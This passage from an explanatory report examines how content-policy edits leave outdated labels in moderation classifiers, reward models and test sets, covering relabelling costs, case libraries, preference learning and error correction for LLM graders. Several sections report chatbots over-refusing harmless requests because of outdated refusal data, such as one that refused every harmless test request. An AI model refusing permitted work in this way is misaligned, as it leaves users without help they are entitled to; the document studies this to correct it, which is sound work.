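If the platform flags everything above 50%, the classifier keeps applying the old rule. Reviewers can change this by labelling 601 more comments of this kind under version 2, which makes 901 new verdicts against 900 old ones. Or they can relabel 301 of the old comments, which leaves 599 old verdicts against 601 new ones. Relabelling takes about half as many labels because each relabelled comment adds a new verdict and removes an old one.

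Not every threshold is 50%. In the system that Halevy and colleagues describe, a platform removes a post automatically only when a classifier is very confident, and sends less certain cases to human reviewers. With invented thresholds for the two actions, the share of old labels that reviewers must replace looks like this:

| Action | Threshold | To stop acting on newly exempt posts | To start acting on newly banned posts |
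|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | 95% | More than 5% | At least 95% |
| Human review | 20% | More than 80% | At least 20% |

Automatic removal adapts quickly to an exemption but very slowly to a new ban. Human reviewers keep receiving exempt posts long after automatic removal of those posts stops.

Random labelling mistakes do much less damage than outdated labels. If reviewers had made 900 mistakes scattered evenly over the 100,000 comments, about 0.9% of the labels on each kind of comment would be wrong. The 900 outdated labels produce the same overall error rate, but that rate doesn't show that they all fall on one kind of comment and outnumber the correct labels there by three to one.

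The size of the disputed group can also depend on the labeller. In the Bluesky experiment from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the model gemma4 changed fewer labels than qwen3.5 each time the instructions became more detailed.

The arithmetic assumes that the classifier can't distinguish old comments from new ones. If the old comments mention last year's budget and the new ones this year's, the classifier may learn to apply version 1 to one topic and version 2 to the other. It would then do well on current comments but apply version 1 when people discussed last year's budget again.

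The classifier also needs enough information to recognize the exemption. Suppose it receives only the text of each comment, not the news story, and so can't distinguish the 1,200 budget comments from 2,000 similar insults that are still banned. Even after reviewers replaced all 900 outdated labels, 2,000 of the 3,200 comments would be labelled "violating", so the classifier would give every comment a 62.5% probability of violating the policy and keep flagging the exempt ones. More relabelling can't solve this, but giving the classifier the news story might.

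Contradictory labels are harmless if the classifier's input identifies the policy each label follows. *CoPE* deliberately trains a classifier on such labels, with the policy text included in the input.

### Slow, error-prone or labour-heavy

A large platform has many classifiers, and one policy edit can affect several of them. Halevy and colleagues, writing about Facebook in 2020, gave the example of political advertising, whose definition often changed. An edit to that definition might change the category of an advertisement for solar panels or a non-political group's call for action on climate change.

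Retraining complex systems quickly was difficult, so a platform might have to choose between applying the new policy late, applying it fast with more mistakes, and relying heavily on human reviewers. A platform that waits keeps collecting training labels under the old policy, while one that uses more reviewers gets new labels for the disputed items, provided the reviewers have learned the new policy.

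They also suggested that when new topics appear, programmers could get training data quickly by writing simple rules that label many items at once, with some errors. The same method could help after a policy edit. For the budget exemption, a rule might mark any old "violating" comment that mentions taxes or school funding as probably exempt. Even if a fifth of those new labels were wrong, the classifier would still be learning from mostly correct labels.

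Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since begun replacing parts of this system. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI, which the company says it designed to be updated and corrected quickly. That should shorten the delay, but Meta gives no figure for how long a policy edit takes to reach its classifiers.

### When the test labels are out of date

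Testing a classifier against old labels can also mislead engineers. If the old and new policies give different labels to a share $d$ of the test items, a classifier that applies the new policy perfectly matches only $1-d$ of the old labels. When $d$ is 20%, it scores 80%, while a classifier that applies the old policy perfectly scores 100%.

For classifiers that make mistakes, let $q_s$ be the share of correct verdicts, by the new policy, on the items where the versions agree, and $q_d$ the share on the items where they disagree. If the only verdicts are "violating" and "not violating", the score against the old labels is

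$$(1-d)\,q_s+d\,(1-q_d)$$

so every improvement on the affected items lowers it. Suppose $d$ is 20% and a classifier is right on 95% of the unaffected items. Retraining raises its accuracy on the affected items from 10% to 90%. Its true accuracy rises from 78% to 94%, but its score against the old labels falls from 94% to 78%.

A partly updated test set may still favour a classifier that follows the old policy. Suppose the policy change affects the labels of a share $d$ of the test items, and a share $b$ of those items still have their old labels. A classifier that follows the new policy perfectly then scores $1-bd$, while one that follows the old policy perfectly scores $1-(1-b)d$. The classifier that follows the new policy scores higher only if $b$ is below one half.

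Labels from an old policy can produce a recognizable pattern of errors. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 items in a test violated the old policy, and a new exemption covers 200 of them. A classifier that applies the new policy perfectly flags the other 200. Against the old labels, its precision (the share of flagged items that violate) is 100%, but its recall (the share of violations that it flags) is only 50%. If the new policy had instead banned 200 more items, recall would be 100% and precision would fall to 67%. So if one measure falls sharply while the other stays the same, engineers should check the labels before blaming the classifier. They can also score the classifier on only the items that the policy change didn't affect. If the loss disappears, the policy change is probably the cause.

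A test matters more when it decides whether a company uses a classifier at all. Meta deploys new AI enforcement systems only after they consistently outperform its existing methods, and compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This comparison guards against outdated labels as long as the reviewers apply the current policy. If Meta instead used stored verdicts made under an earlier policy as the standard, the same requirement would favour the system that had not adapted to the current one.

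### The CaseLaw experiment

*Case as Judge* presents CaseLaw, a method of moderating content with a library of past cases. The researchers, mostly at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), built a dataset to test what happens when the labels on the same content change.

The dataset contains 50,000 public posts about antagonism between men and women. Twenty expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk, from safe to high. They worked in five rounds, and after each round colleagues checked a random 10% of the labels without seeing the original verdicts. If agreement was 95% or lower, the moderators had to label the posts again. The researchers used 40,000 posts for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing.

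To simulate a policy change, content-safety experts wrote four exemptions:

- Emotional posts without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship
- Constructive posts, such as accounts of men and women settling a dispute
- Legal or safety information that doesn't refer to real events or public controversies
- Factual accounts of one person that don't generalize to a whole sex

Posts that met an exemption were moved to a lower risk level, which changed 10,000 labels, or 20% of the dataset. The methods under test received no information about which posts were exempt or why.

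CaseLaw first turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the riskiest phrases word for word. It then finds the 16 most similar cases in its library. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. After the policy change, the researchers updated the affected cases in the library but did not change the models.

The table compares CaseLaw with five alternatives, using averages over the four levels of risk. The fine-tuned model was trained on labelled posts and information about the policy. Class-RAG is also a fine-tuned classifier, but it uses an editable library of examples. The "fixed few-shot" model received examples from a library that stayed the same after the policy change, and the "zero-shot" model received the policy without examples. Llama Guard is a general-purpose safety classifier.

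| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Fixed few-shot | 64.9% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 50.1% |
| Zero-shot | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points on either measure, while the fine-tuned model lost 11 or 12. But the paper doesn't say whether the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels, or whether they updated Class-RAG's library. If they did neither, the experiment compares an updated system with two outdated ones.

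A rough calculation fits that reading. Suppose the fine-tuned model kept applying the old policy, was right about 77% of the time on both affected and unaffected posts, and spread its errors evenly over the wrong levels. It would match about 63% of the new labels, which is close to its measured recall of 65.6%.

Outdated training can't explain the whole drop in performance. Llama Guard ran in its original form, without training on Xiaohongshu's old labels, and its recall still fell by almost nine points. The exempt posts still look risky, so the new labels are probably harder to predict for any system that relies on surface cues.

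CaseLaw also had access to many new expert verdicts, covering about 8,000 of the 40,000 posts available for its library if the changed labels were spread evenly. A fair test would retrain the fine-tuned model on the same verdicts. The model might then recover much of its lost accuracy, although CaseLaw would still have the advantage that an updated case takes effect without retraining.

The majority problem also affects case libraries. Suppose moderators have updated 60% of the affected cases, and a new post retrieves 16 of them at random. The new verdict gets a majority about 72% of the time, and another 14% of votes are ties. Once retrained on the same labels, a well-calibrated classifier with a threshold of one half would apply the new rule every time. CaseLaw therefore depends on a thorough search for affected cases.

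The library also has to be large and balanced. CaseLaw's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 83.8% to 64.0% when the library had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Exemptions move cases towards lower risk levels, so a large policy change could unbalance a library.

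Every changed label moved down, so the experiment can't show how the methods would handle a new ban. The policy change was simulated on one topic and one platform, mostly by the platform's own staff. Real policy changes may also affect far fewer than 20% of posts.

### Refusals and preferences from an old policy

A chatbot's training examples can contradict one another in the same way. If three quarters of the example answers to some kind of request are refusals and the rest are helpful, a model that imitates them will tend to refuse about three times in four. No threshold makes these refusals consistent, so a user who is refused may get an answer by asking again.

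Many developers also train on preferences. Labellers choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. In the usual model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. If a share $a$ of the labels follow an old policy that favours refusing, the reward model learns

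$$r(\text{refusal})-r(\text{answer})=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The difference is 1.1 when $a$ is 75% and zero when $a$ is 50%. Further training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score, so it can end up refusing much more often than 75% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the switch doesn't have to happen at one half. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects labellers' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The policy version fits this definition. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

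Suppose a user asks for help making the church comment punchier, and the chatbot could refuse, edit it lightly or write a much harsher version. The old policy ranks refusal first, the light edit second and the harsh version last. The new one ranks the light edit first, the harsh version second and refusal last. With 60% of the labels from the old policy, the results are:

| Answer | Beats refusal | Beats light edit | Beats harsh version | Average |
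|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Light edit | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Harsh version | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The light edit ranks first even though a refusal is still the preferred answer in most labels. In this example, refusal ranks first only when more than two thirds of the labels are old. The point at which a chatbot changes its behaviour therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer included in the comparisons.

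The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them all. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models learn from a small sample and have to generalize across prompts. The ranking is therefore only approximate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect such conflicts. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score, and a wide range suggests that labellers used different criteria. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The method detected the conflict without information about which criterion each labeller had used. A developer could use it to find requests that a policy edit may have affected, but a wide range could also mean that labellers disagreed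 under a single policy.

Another option is to give old labels less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) note in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that standard training gives outdated preferences the same weight as recent ones and treats the change as noise. Their method multiplies a label's weight by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each time step that has passed. It beat standard training in experiments with a simulated change in preferences, and matched it when preferences stayed the same.

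For the comments about religious groups, suppose reviewers made the 900 old labels a year before the 300 new ones. With $\gamma=0.95$ per month, the old labels count as 486 and still outweigh the new ones, but with $\gamma=0.9$ they count as only 254 and no longer do. Discounting by age also reduces the weight of correct labels on items the edit didn't affect. That loss may be acceptable when tastes drift and nobody knows exactly what has changed. After a policy edit, however, the developer has the old and new texts and can look for the affected items directly.

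Developers can also keep the prompts and answers and replace only the preference labels. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) relabelled HH-RLHF with an automated method based on safety rules, then trained one reward model on the original labels and one on the new ones. This isolates the effect of the labels, and the paper presents the results as evidence that its method can improve on human annotation. But the paper compared the reward models on a public benchmark that has its own labels, so the comparison favours whichever training labels are closer to the benchmark's safety standard.

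### What OpenAI has said about outdated safety data

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) warned in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that human safety data "can become outdated" as guidelines evolve, and that fixing it often means expensive relabelling or new data. In one experiment, they trained a reward model on outdated safety data, and the chatbot trained with that model refused too many harmless requests.

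The age of the data may not have been the only cause, because the first attempt with fresh human labels also produced an overcautious chatbot, which refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the training data for such requests included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, so a developer can't assume that outdated refusals are harmless just because they are a tiny share of the data.

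Their remedy was to write parts of the policy as short statements, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response refuses". A grader estimates whether each statement is true of an answer, and the weighted results are added to the reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{reward model}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is mostly the estimated probability that a statement is true and $w_i$ is its weight. After a policy edit, engineers can change the rules and recalculate the weights in minutes on a laptop. When Mu and colleagues added these rewards to the reward model trained on outdated data, the chatbot became safer and over-refusals fell by 10%. With the fresh human labels, over-refusals fell by 16%. The old preferences remain in the first term, however, so the new rules have to outweigh them. The grader also depends on a gold set of 518 answers, which may need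 new labels after an edit.

Later that year, OpenAI began generating safety examples from the policy itself. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a model receives a request with the relevant policy text, reasons about the policy and answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the example and trains the model on the rest, so the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it. No human has to write or label the answers, and OpenAI can generate new ones if the policy changes. But a model already trained this way may keep reasoning from the old wording until OpenAI retrains it.

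In 2025, OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour in a way that affected many old refusals. Models previously had to refuse any request that sought, or closely resembled a request for, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that models can now answer some requests they previously refused. For example, they can answer a question about the most effective strategies of car thieves with a broad overview of well-known methods.

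This edit is harder to apply to old data than an exemption, because the old rule applied to the request and the new one applies to the answer. A stored label of "refuse this request" doesn't show whether a particular overview would be acceptable. To relabel the example, someone has to write or generate possible answers and judge each one.

A policy change can make old training examples too permissive or too strict. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, a model trained with refusals, for the exact electrical settings to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The request sounded technical and showed no harmful intent, and o3 answered in full. GPT-5, trained with a newer method, declined to give the settings and offered safer help. An old training example with an answer like o3's would now teach the model to break the policy.

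Outdated refusals are harder to spot than dangerous answers because a refusal rarely violates the new policy, so a developer that searches its old data only for violations will miss them. The chatbot's over-refusal rate under the new policy will reveal the problem, but its violation rate won't. Yuan and colleagues multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score to get the reward, so a bare refusal can be perfectly safe and still receive a low reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces over-refusal partly to the guidelines that developers used to select training data. It cites an early chatbot that misread a question about how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program, and says the accepted remedy is to change the training data.

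## Relabelling after a policy change and what it costs

After a policy edit, a company can relabel all its stored items, relabel only a gold set or the items the edit could affect, or discard the old labels and start again. It can also relabel everything with a language model and have people check the items whose new labels differ from the old ones. The best choice depends on what the labels are for. A few thousand new labels may be enough to estimate how much the edit changed a violation rate, but a training set may need every outdated label replaced.

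### What the labels cost

The wages for relabelling are

$$\text{cost} = N \times k \times \frac{m}{60} \times w$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $k$ the number of reviewers who see each one, $m$ the minutes per review and $w$ the hourly wage. For 200,000 items, three reviewers, one minute and $30 an hour, that makes 10,000 hours and $300,000, or $1.50 an item. The table applies this price to an edit that changes 20% of the labels.

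| Option | Items that people label | Wages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | 200,000 | $300,000 | Slow and expensive |
| Relabel a gold set | 2,000 | $3,000 | The other labels stay out of date |
| Relabel the items the edit could affect | At least 40,000 | At least $60,000 | The search for them can miss some |
| Discard the old labels | As many new items as training needs | $1.50 an item | Correct labels are lost too |
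| Have a model relabel and people check disagreements | About 40,000, if the model is accurate | About $60,000, plus computing | Nobody checks the model's other verdicts |

If the 2,000 gold items are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a disagreement share of 20% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{2000}}\approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. For 1% of the full price, the company learns that the edit changed between 18% and 22% of its labels, but not which ones. Small disagreement shares are harder to measure. If the two versions disagree on one item in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two such items, and about one sample in seven will contain none.

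Annotators' wages vary widely. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes hiring an Indian company for 5,000 hours of annotation at €4.50 an hour per annotator. At that rate, 10,000 hours would cost €45,000. Experts in a content policy cost more than these workers, who marked objects in photographs.

A company can also save money by calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree on whether an item violates the policy, since a third can't change the majority when they agree. If the first two agree on 90% of items, this cuts the bill from $300,000 to $210,000. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which reviews would be redundant. On two image datasets, they cut more than 35% of repeat reviews and kept over 99.9% of the majority labels. Such predictions are riskier just after a policy edit, when nobody knows yet which items will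 divide the reviewers.

### Costs outside the formula

The formula assumes that a clear guideline exists and that reviewers have learned it. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe regular sessions at OpenAI on ambiguous cases and on items where outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed. Staff then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples.

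The guideline can also change while people are relabelling. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images of ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark. They had to revise their guidelines repeatedly because annotators kept finding new edge cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, which the team had expected to settle in advance using earlier research on ImageNet's flaws. The annotators then began a second pass through images they had already labelled. If a safety team changed its guideline halfway through the 200,000 items, and the change could affect a quarter of the finished half, the second pass would add $37,500.

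*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, gives figures for expert labelling. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels need several rounds of feedback and correction, and each round adds several weeks. Expanding the set from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of human labelling at least tenfold.

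One minute per review looks optimistic given those figures. If a single expert produces 300 labels in a 40-hour week, each label takes eight minutes and the gold set costs $24,000 instead of $3,000. If the whole team produces 300 labels a week, reviewing 2,000 items three times takes 20 weeks. Facebook revised its hate-speech policy twice in three months in 2020, so a gold set that takes 20 weeks could be out of date before it is finished.

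To reduce the number of labels needed, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. With a few hundred examples, these classifiers often matched or beat models trained conventionally on tens of thousands of labelled examples. If that holds beyond the three Meta tasks in the study, a company could relabel a few hundred well-chosen items after a policy change and set aside the rest of its old training data.

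Relabelling also exposes people to harmful material, and the cheaper strategies increase the share of harmful posts they see. Reviewing 4,000 posts previously labelled as violating, three times each, takes 200 hours, almost all of it spent looking at harmful material. Dobi and colleagues give this exposure as a reason to have a language model do most of the labelling at Pinterest, with trained professionals checking a small part.

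### Pinterest's two columns of gold labels

Tian and colleagues describe how Pinterest keeps both the old and new labels when experts relabel its gold set after a policy edit. The company then charts the "policy delta" in a Sankey diagram, where the width of each band shows how many items moved from one label to another. Policy and product teams can see the edit's effect before anyone changes a reviewer's instructions or a grader's prompt.

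The flows contain more information than the totals, as in this invented gold set of 2,000 items.

| | New label: violating | New label: not violating |
|---|---|---|
| Old label: violating | 700 | 300 |
| Old label: not violating | 100 | 900 |

The edit changed the labels of 400 of the 2,000 items (20%), with 300 becoming acceptable and 100 becoming violating. Because these changes partly offset each other, the number of violations falls only from 1,000 to 800, which might look like a simple loosening that affects 10% of items.

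In the second stage, Pinterest scores every labeller against the new labels alone. That includes single reviewers, majorities of three and each combination of language model and prompt. In the adult content benchmark, which used one policy, a majority of three caught 4.0 percentage points more of the violations than a single non-expert reviewer, and its false alarm rate was 2.8 points lower. GPT-5 with one prompt caught 13.5 points more than the single reviewer, but its false alarm rate was 16.5 points higher. With a prompt designed to avoid false alarms, it caught 10.3 points fewer than the reviewer, and its false alarm rate was half a point lower. A company that changes its prompt and its policy at the same time could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of the policy.

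The overall score can hide a decline in how well a labeller applies rules the edit didn't change, although Tian and colleagues argue that it is enough to reveal one. Suppose the edit changed 400 of the 2,000 labels, and retraining raises a labeller's accuracy on those from 20% to 80% but lowers it on the other 1,600 from 95% to 90%. Overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 88%. Pinterest could catch the decline by using its two columns to score the changed and unchanged items separately.

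A gold set can show the effect of a policy edit only on the kinds of content it contains. If a new rule bans fake nude images and the gold set has none, relabelling the set will make the rule appear to have no effect. Pinterest reduces this risk by adding items that least resemble the existing gold set. It also tracks how many of 256 groups of visually similar content the set covers. Even so, someone may have to search for examples of newly banned content.

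A narrower definition can leave too few violations to test with. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on Google's image classifier of the same name, relabelled part of UnsafeBench, a public test set, under Google's own policies. So few images still counted as dangerous or violent that the paper reported false alarm rates for those categories instead of its usual measure. On dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 caught 100% of the remaining violations and two rival models each caught 80%. With only five violations left, a single image would produce that gap.

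### Relabelling only the old violations

The items that reviewers marked as violating the old policy are the cheapest to relabel because there are so few of them. But relabelling only these items finds those that the new policy permits and misses previously acceptable items that it now bans. Suppose 4,000 items in a dataset of 200,000 violated the old policy, and the new policy permits 1,000 of these but bans 1,500 others that used to be acceptable. Relabelling only the 4,000 would correct 1,000 labels and leave 1,500 wrong.

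| | Violating items | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 4,000 | 2.00% |
| After relabelling only the old violations | 3,000 | 1.50% |
| After relabelling everything | 4,500 | 2.25% |

The partial relabelling costs only $6,000, but it shows the rate falling by a quarter when the edit actually raised it by an eighth. In a training set, the 1,500 newly banned items would keep their "not violating" labels and train a classifier to allow such content.

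Relabelling only the old violations is safe when an edit only removes prohibitions, since no acceptable item can then become a violation. When an edit only adds prohibitions, the old violations keep their labels, but relabelling the other 196,000 items would cost $294,000. Applying a new ban to old data therefore costs much more than applying an exemption of the same size.

*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which Google widened a category of products to include accessories and parts. The engineers could no longer trust any of the old "not in the category" labels and had to relabel or discard them. The old positive labels should have remained valid, but including them slightly lowered the new classifier's F1 score, perhaps because so few of them were for accessories.

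A developer replaced the old labels with eight short programs that voted on each item, using clues such as keywords and their translations. The resulting classifier matched one trained on 12,000 hand-labelled examples and came within 5.1 F1 points of one trained on 50,000. At $1.50 an item, the two hand-labelled sets would cost $18,000 and $75,000. It can therefore be sensible to stop using old labels for training, provided the company still stores them for comparing rates.

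Relabelling only a random sample is enough to estimate a rate, and it avoids most of the $294,000 cost. A sample of 2,000 of the 196,000 items would contain about 15 that the new policy bans. The estimate would be 1,500 newly banned items, give or take 750, which puts the new violation rate between 1.9% and 2.6%. That range excludes the misleading 1.5% but is too wide to show whether the rate rose or fell.

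A targeted sample does better. Suppose a keyword search picks out 10,000 items on the newly banned subject, including 1,400 of the 1,500 new violations. If experts label a random 1,000 of these items, they can estimate the number of violations in all 10,000 to within about 215. Adding the 3,000 old violations that remain gives a total of at least 4,185, so the rate clearly rose. The team also has to sample the 186,000 items that the search passed over. Even if a sample of 1,000 contained no violations, the rest could still contain up to about 560.

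Pinterest uses a similar method for its daily prevalence samples. It samples items more often when its safety models give them a higher risk score, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In three policy areas, this produced 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample of the same size. After a new ban, the scores may be poor because the safety models were trained on the old rule. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, badly degraded scores caused almost no bias but made the margin of error 63% wider.

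### Having a language model relabel

When Pinterest switched from majority votes of three reviewers to a language model for measuring prevalence, its costs fell by a factor of more than 30 and the work took a tenth of the time, according to Tian and colleagues. At that ratio, relabelling the 200,000 items would cost less than $10,000. Engineers can also give a model new instructions in seconds, whereas a global workforce needs retraining.

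The model's verdicts still need checking. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested dividing the work between GPT-4o and people on 1,592 comments from German newspaper sites. The researchers ran the model three times on each comment and compared the majority verdict with the existing label. Where the two differed, three annotators independently reviewed the comment without seeing the verdict or the label. People therefore had to review only a fifth of the dataset.

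Of the 313 disputed labels, the annotators changed 201 and kept 112. If the researchers had accepted all of GPT-4o's verdicts, more than a third of the changes would have been wrong by the annotators' standard. The annotators disagreed with each other on 158 of the comments, so many of the disputed cases were hard for people too. Volkov and colleagues similarly report that, for difficult images, annotators accepted GPT-4o's suggestion in about half of the disagreements.

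Relabelling raised the share of German comments labelled as hate speech from 20.7% to 25.2%, although the guideline stayed the same. The annotators moved 137 comments into the hate-speech category and 64 out of it. This 4.5-point rise came from the labellers and is larger than the effect of many policy edits. A company that relabels for the first time just after a policy edit would also correct years of old mistakes, and could attribute the whole change to the new policy. Experts can separate the two effects by relabelling a sample under both versions of the policy.

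Experts who review only the items where the model and the old label disagree will miss the items where both are wrong. After a new ban, a model that misses newly banned content will agree with the old "not violating" labels. In the earlier example, a model that recognized 80% of the 1,500 newly banned items would leave the other 300 with outdated labels that no reviewer would see. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the items where the model and the old labels agree.

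The relabelling also favours GPT-4o in later tests, because it could correct only wrong labels that disagreed with GPT-4o's majority verdict. After the relabelling, GPT-4o's recall with one example in its prompt rose from 77% to 95%, while the recall of OpenAI's separate moderation tool rose from 70% to 77%. Part of GPT-4o's gain may be real, since many old labels were wrong.

The savings depend on how often the model flags correct labels as wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used language models to direct human relabelling of two datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas. The method worked because the models rarely flagged correct formulas, and the paper advises checking that this holds on a small set before using a new model or dataset.

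Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used a method that needs no outside model. They split their training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged the labels that differed from the models' predictions and had people audit a random portion. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, they relabelled everything flagged. This finds scattered mistakes, but if all the data followed the old policy, it would miss labels that a policy change had made wrong, because both models would learn the same outdated rule. The audit is still a good way to decide whether a larger round of relabelling is worth paying for.

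### Correcting for the labeller's errors

A company that relies on a grader can correct its measured rate without relabelling every item. The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the false alarm rate $f$ from the measured rate and divides the result by $r-f$, where $r$ is the catch rate. The company estimates $r$ and $f$ by running the grader on items people have already labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes.

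The invented exemption for budget debates lowered prevalence from 0.10% to 0.06%, and this example assumes a grader that catches 90% of violations under both versions of the policy.

| | True rate | False alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.190% |
| Version 2, grader equally accurate | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.154% |
| Version 2, grader confused by the exemption | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.204% |

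In the last row, the measured rate rises even though the true rate falls by 40%. The policy effect is 0.04 percentage points, but the grader's misses reduce it to 0.036 points. A larger increase than that in the false alarm rate, about 36 extra mistakes in every 100,000 acceptable items, hides the fall completely.

Correcting with the new false alarm rate recovers the true prevalence of 0.06%, while correcting with the old one gives 0.116%, so prevalence appears to have risen. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of reversal when one set of error rates is reused to compare two AI models. In a test on biology questions, the graders were much less reliable on one model's answers than on the other's, and the shared correction ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler shows that the bias grows as $r-f$ shrinks, so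 an outdated error rate distorts the estimate more when the grader is weak.

Estimating a small false alarm rate is expensive. At a rate of 0.15%, a gold set with 1,000 acceptable items would contain one or two false alarms on average, and the margin of error would be about 0.24 percentage points, six times the policy effect. Narrowing it to 0.02 points takes about 144,000 acceptable items, or $216,000 at $1.50 each. The correction could then cost almost as much as relabelling the whole archive.

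Having experts check only the items that the grader flagged is much cheaper. The grader flags 0.204% of items, so it has to process about 980,000 to flag 2,000, which would take Pinterest's system about a day. Checking those 2,000 flags would cost $3,000, and experts would confirm about 530 of them. Dividing 530 by 980,000, and then by the 90% catch rate, gives the true rate of 0.06%, with a margin of error of about 0.005 percentage points.

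This shortcut still depends on the catch rate. If it had fallen to 70% without anyone noticing, the estimate would be 0.047%. But that error is proportional to the true rate, whereas false alarms can outnumber real violations when violations are rare.

The correction also fails when the measured rate is close to the false alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. In a test on 164 pairs, it recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. If the measured rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero. For a measured rate of 10%, the formula gives 8.1%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate of about 1% to 9%, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

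No correction works if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the failures in a customer-facing AI system. Without separate human labels, a 0% reading from such a judge can't put a limit on the true failure rate. The same problem can happen after a new ban if the grader still has its old instructions and passes every newly banned item.

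Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and monitors the grader's errors. Dobi and colleagues recommend correcting the rate once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. In the budget example, the false alarm rate is already more than half of the measured rate before the edit. Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates from a random subsample of the items used to measure prevalence, rather than from a gold set, because gold sets contain so many hard cases.

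When prevalence jumps, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends experts the violations that contributed most to the estimate. If the grader caused the jump, Pinterest updates the error rates, applies the correction and backfills the affected days.

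## Classifiers that take the policy as an input

An ordinary classifier needs new labels and retraining after every policy edit. A policy-conditioned classifier receives the policy text along with each item and is trained to judge the item by that text. When the policy changes, the company replaces the text without retraining the model. *CoPE*, a paper from the company Zentropi and Stanford University, describes this as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task.

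These classifiers help with comparability because a single one can label the same archive under any version of the policy whose text survives. In the example with two periods of 10,000 chatbot answers, a company could get all four rates by running all 20,000 answers through the classifier once with each policy. CoPE takes less than 0.2 seconds per verdict on one data-centre GPU, so the 40,000 verdicts would take at most about two and a quarter hours. Three reviewers spending a minute each on every verdict would need 2,000 hours of work. A case library like CaseLaw also avoids retraining, but moderators still have to relabel the affected cases.

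This assumes that the classifier's verdict depends on the policy text it is given. Language models learn common ideas of what is hateful or obscene in general training, and a model can score well on a conventional policy by applying those ideas and ignoring the text. This failure becomes visible only when the policy departs from convention, for example by exempting insults in a budget debate.

### How CoPE learns to follow the text

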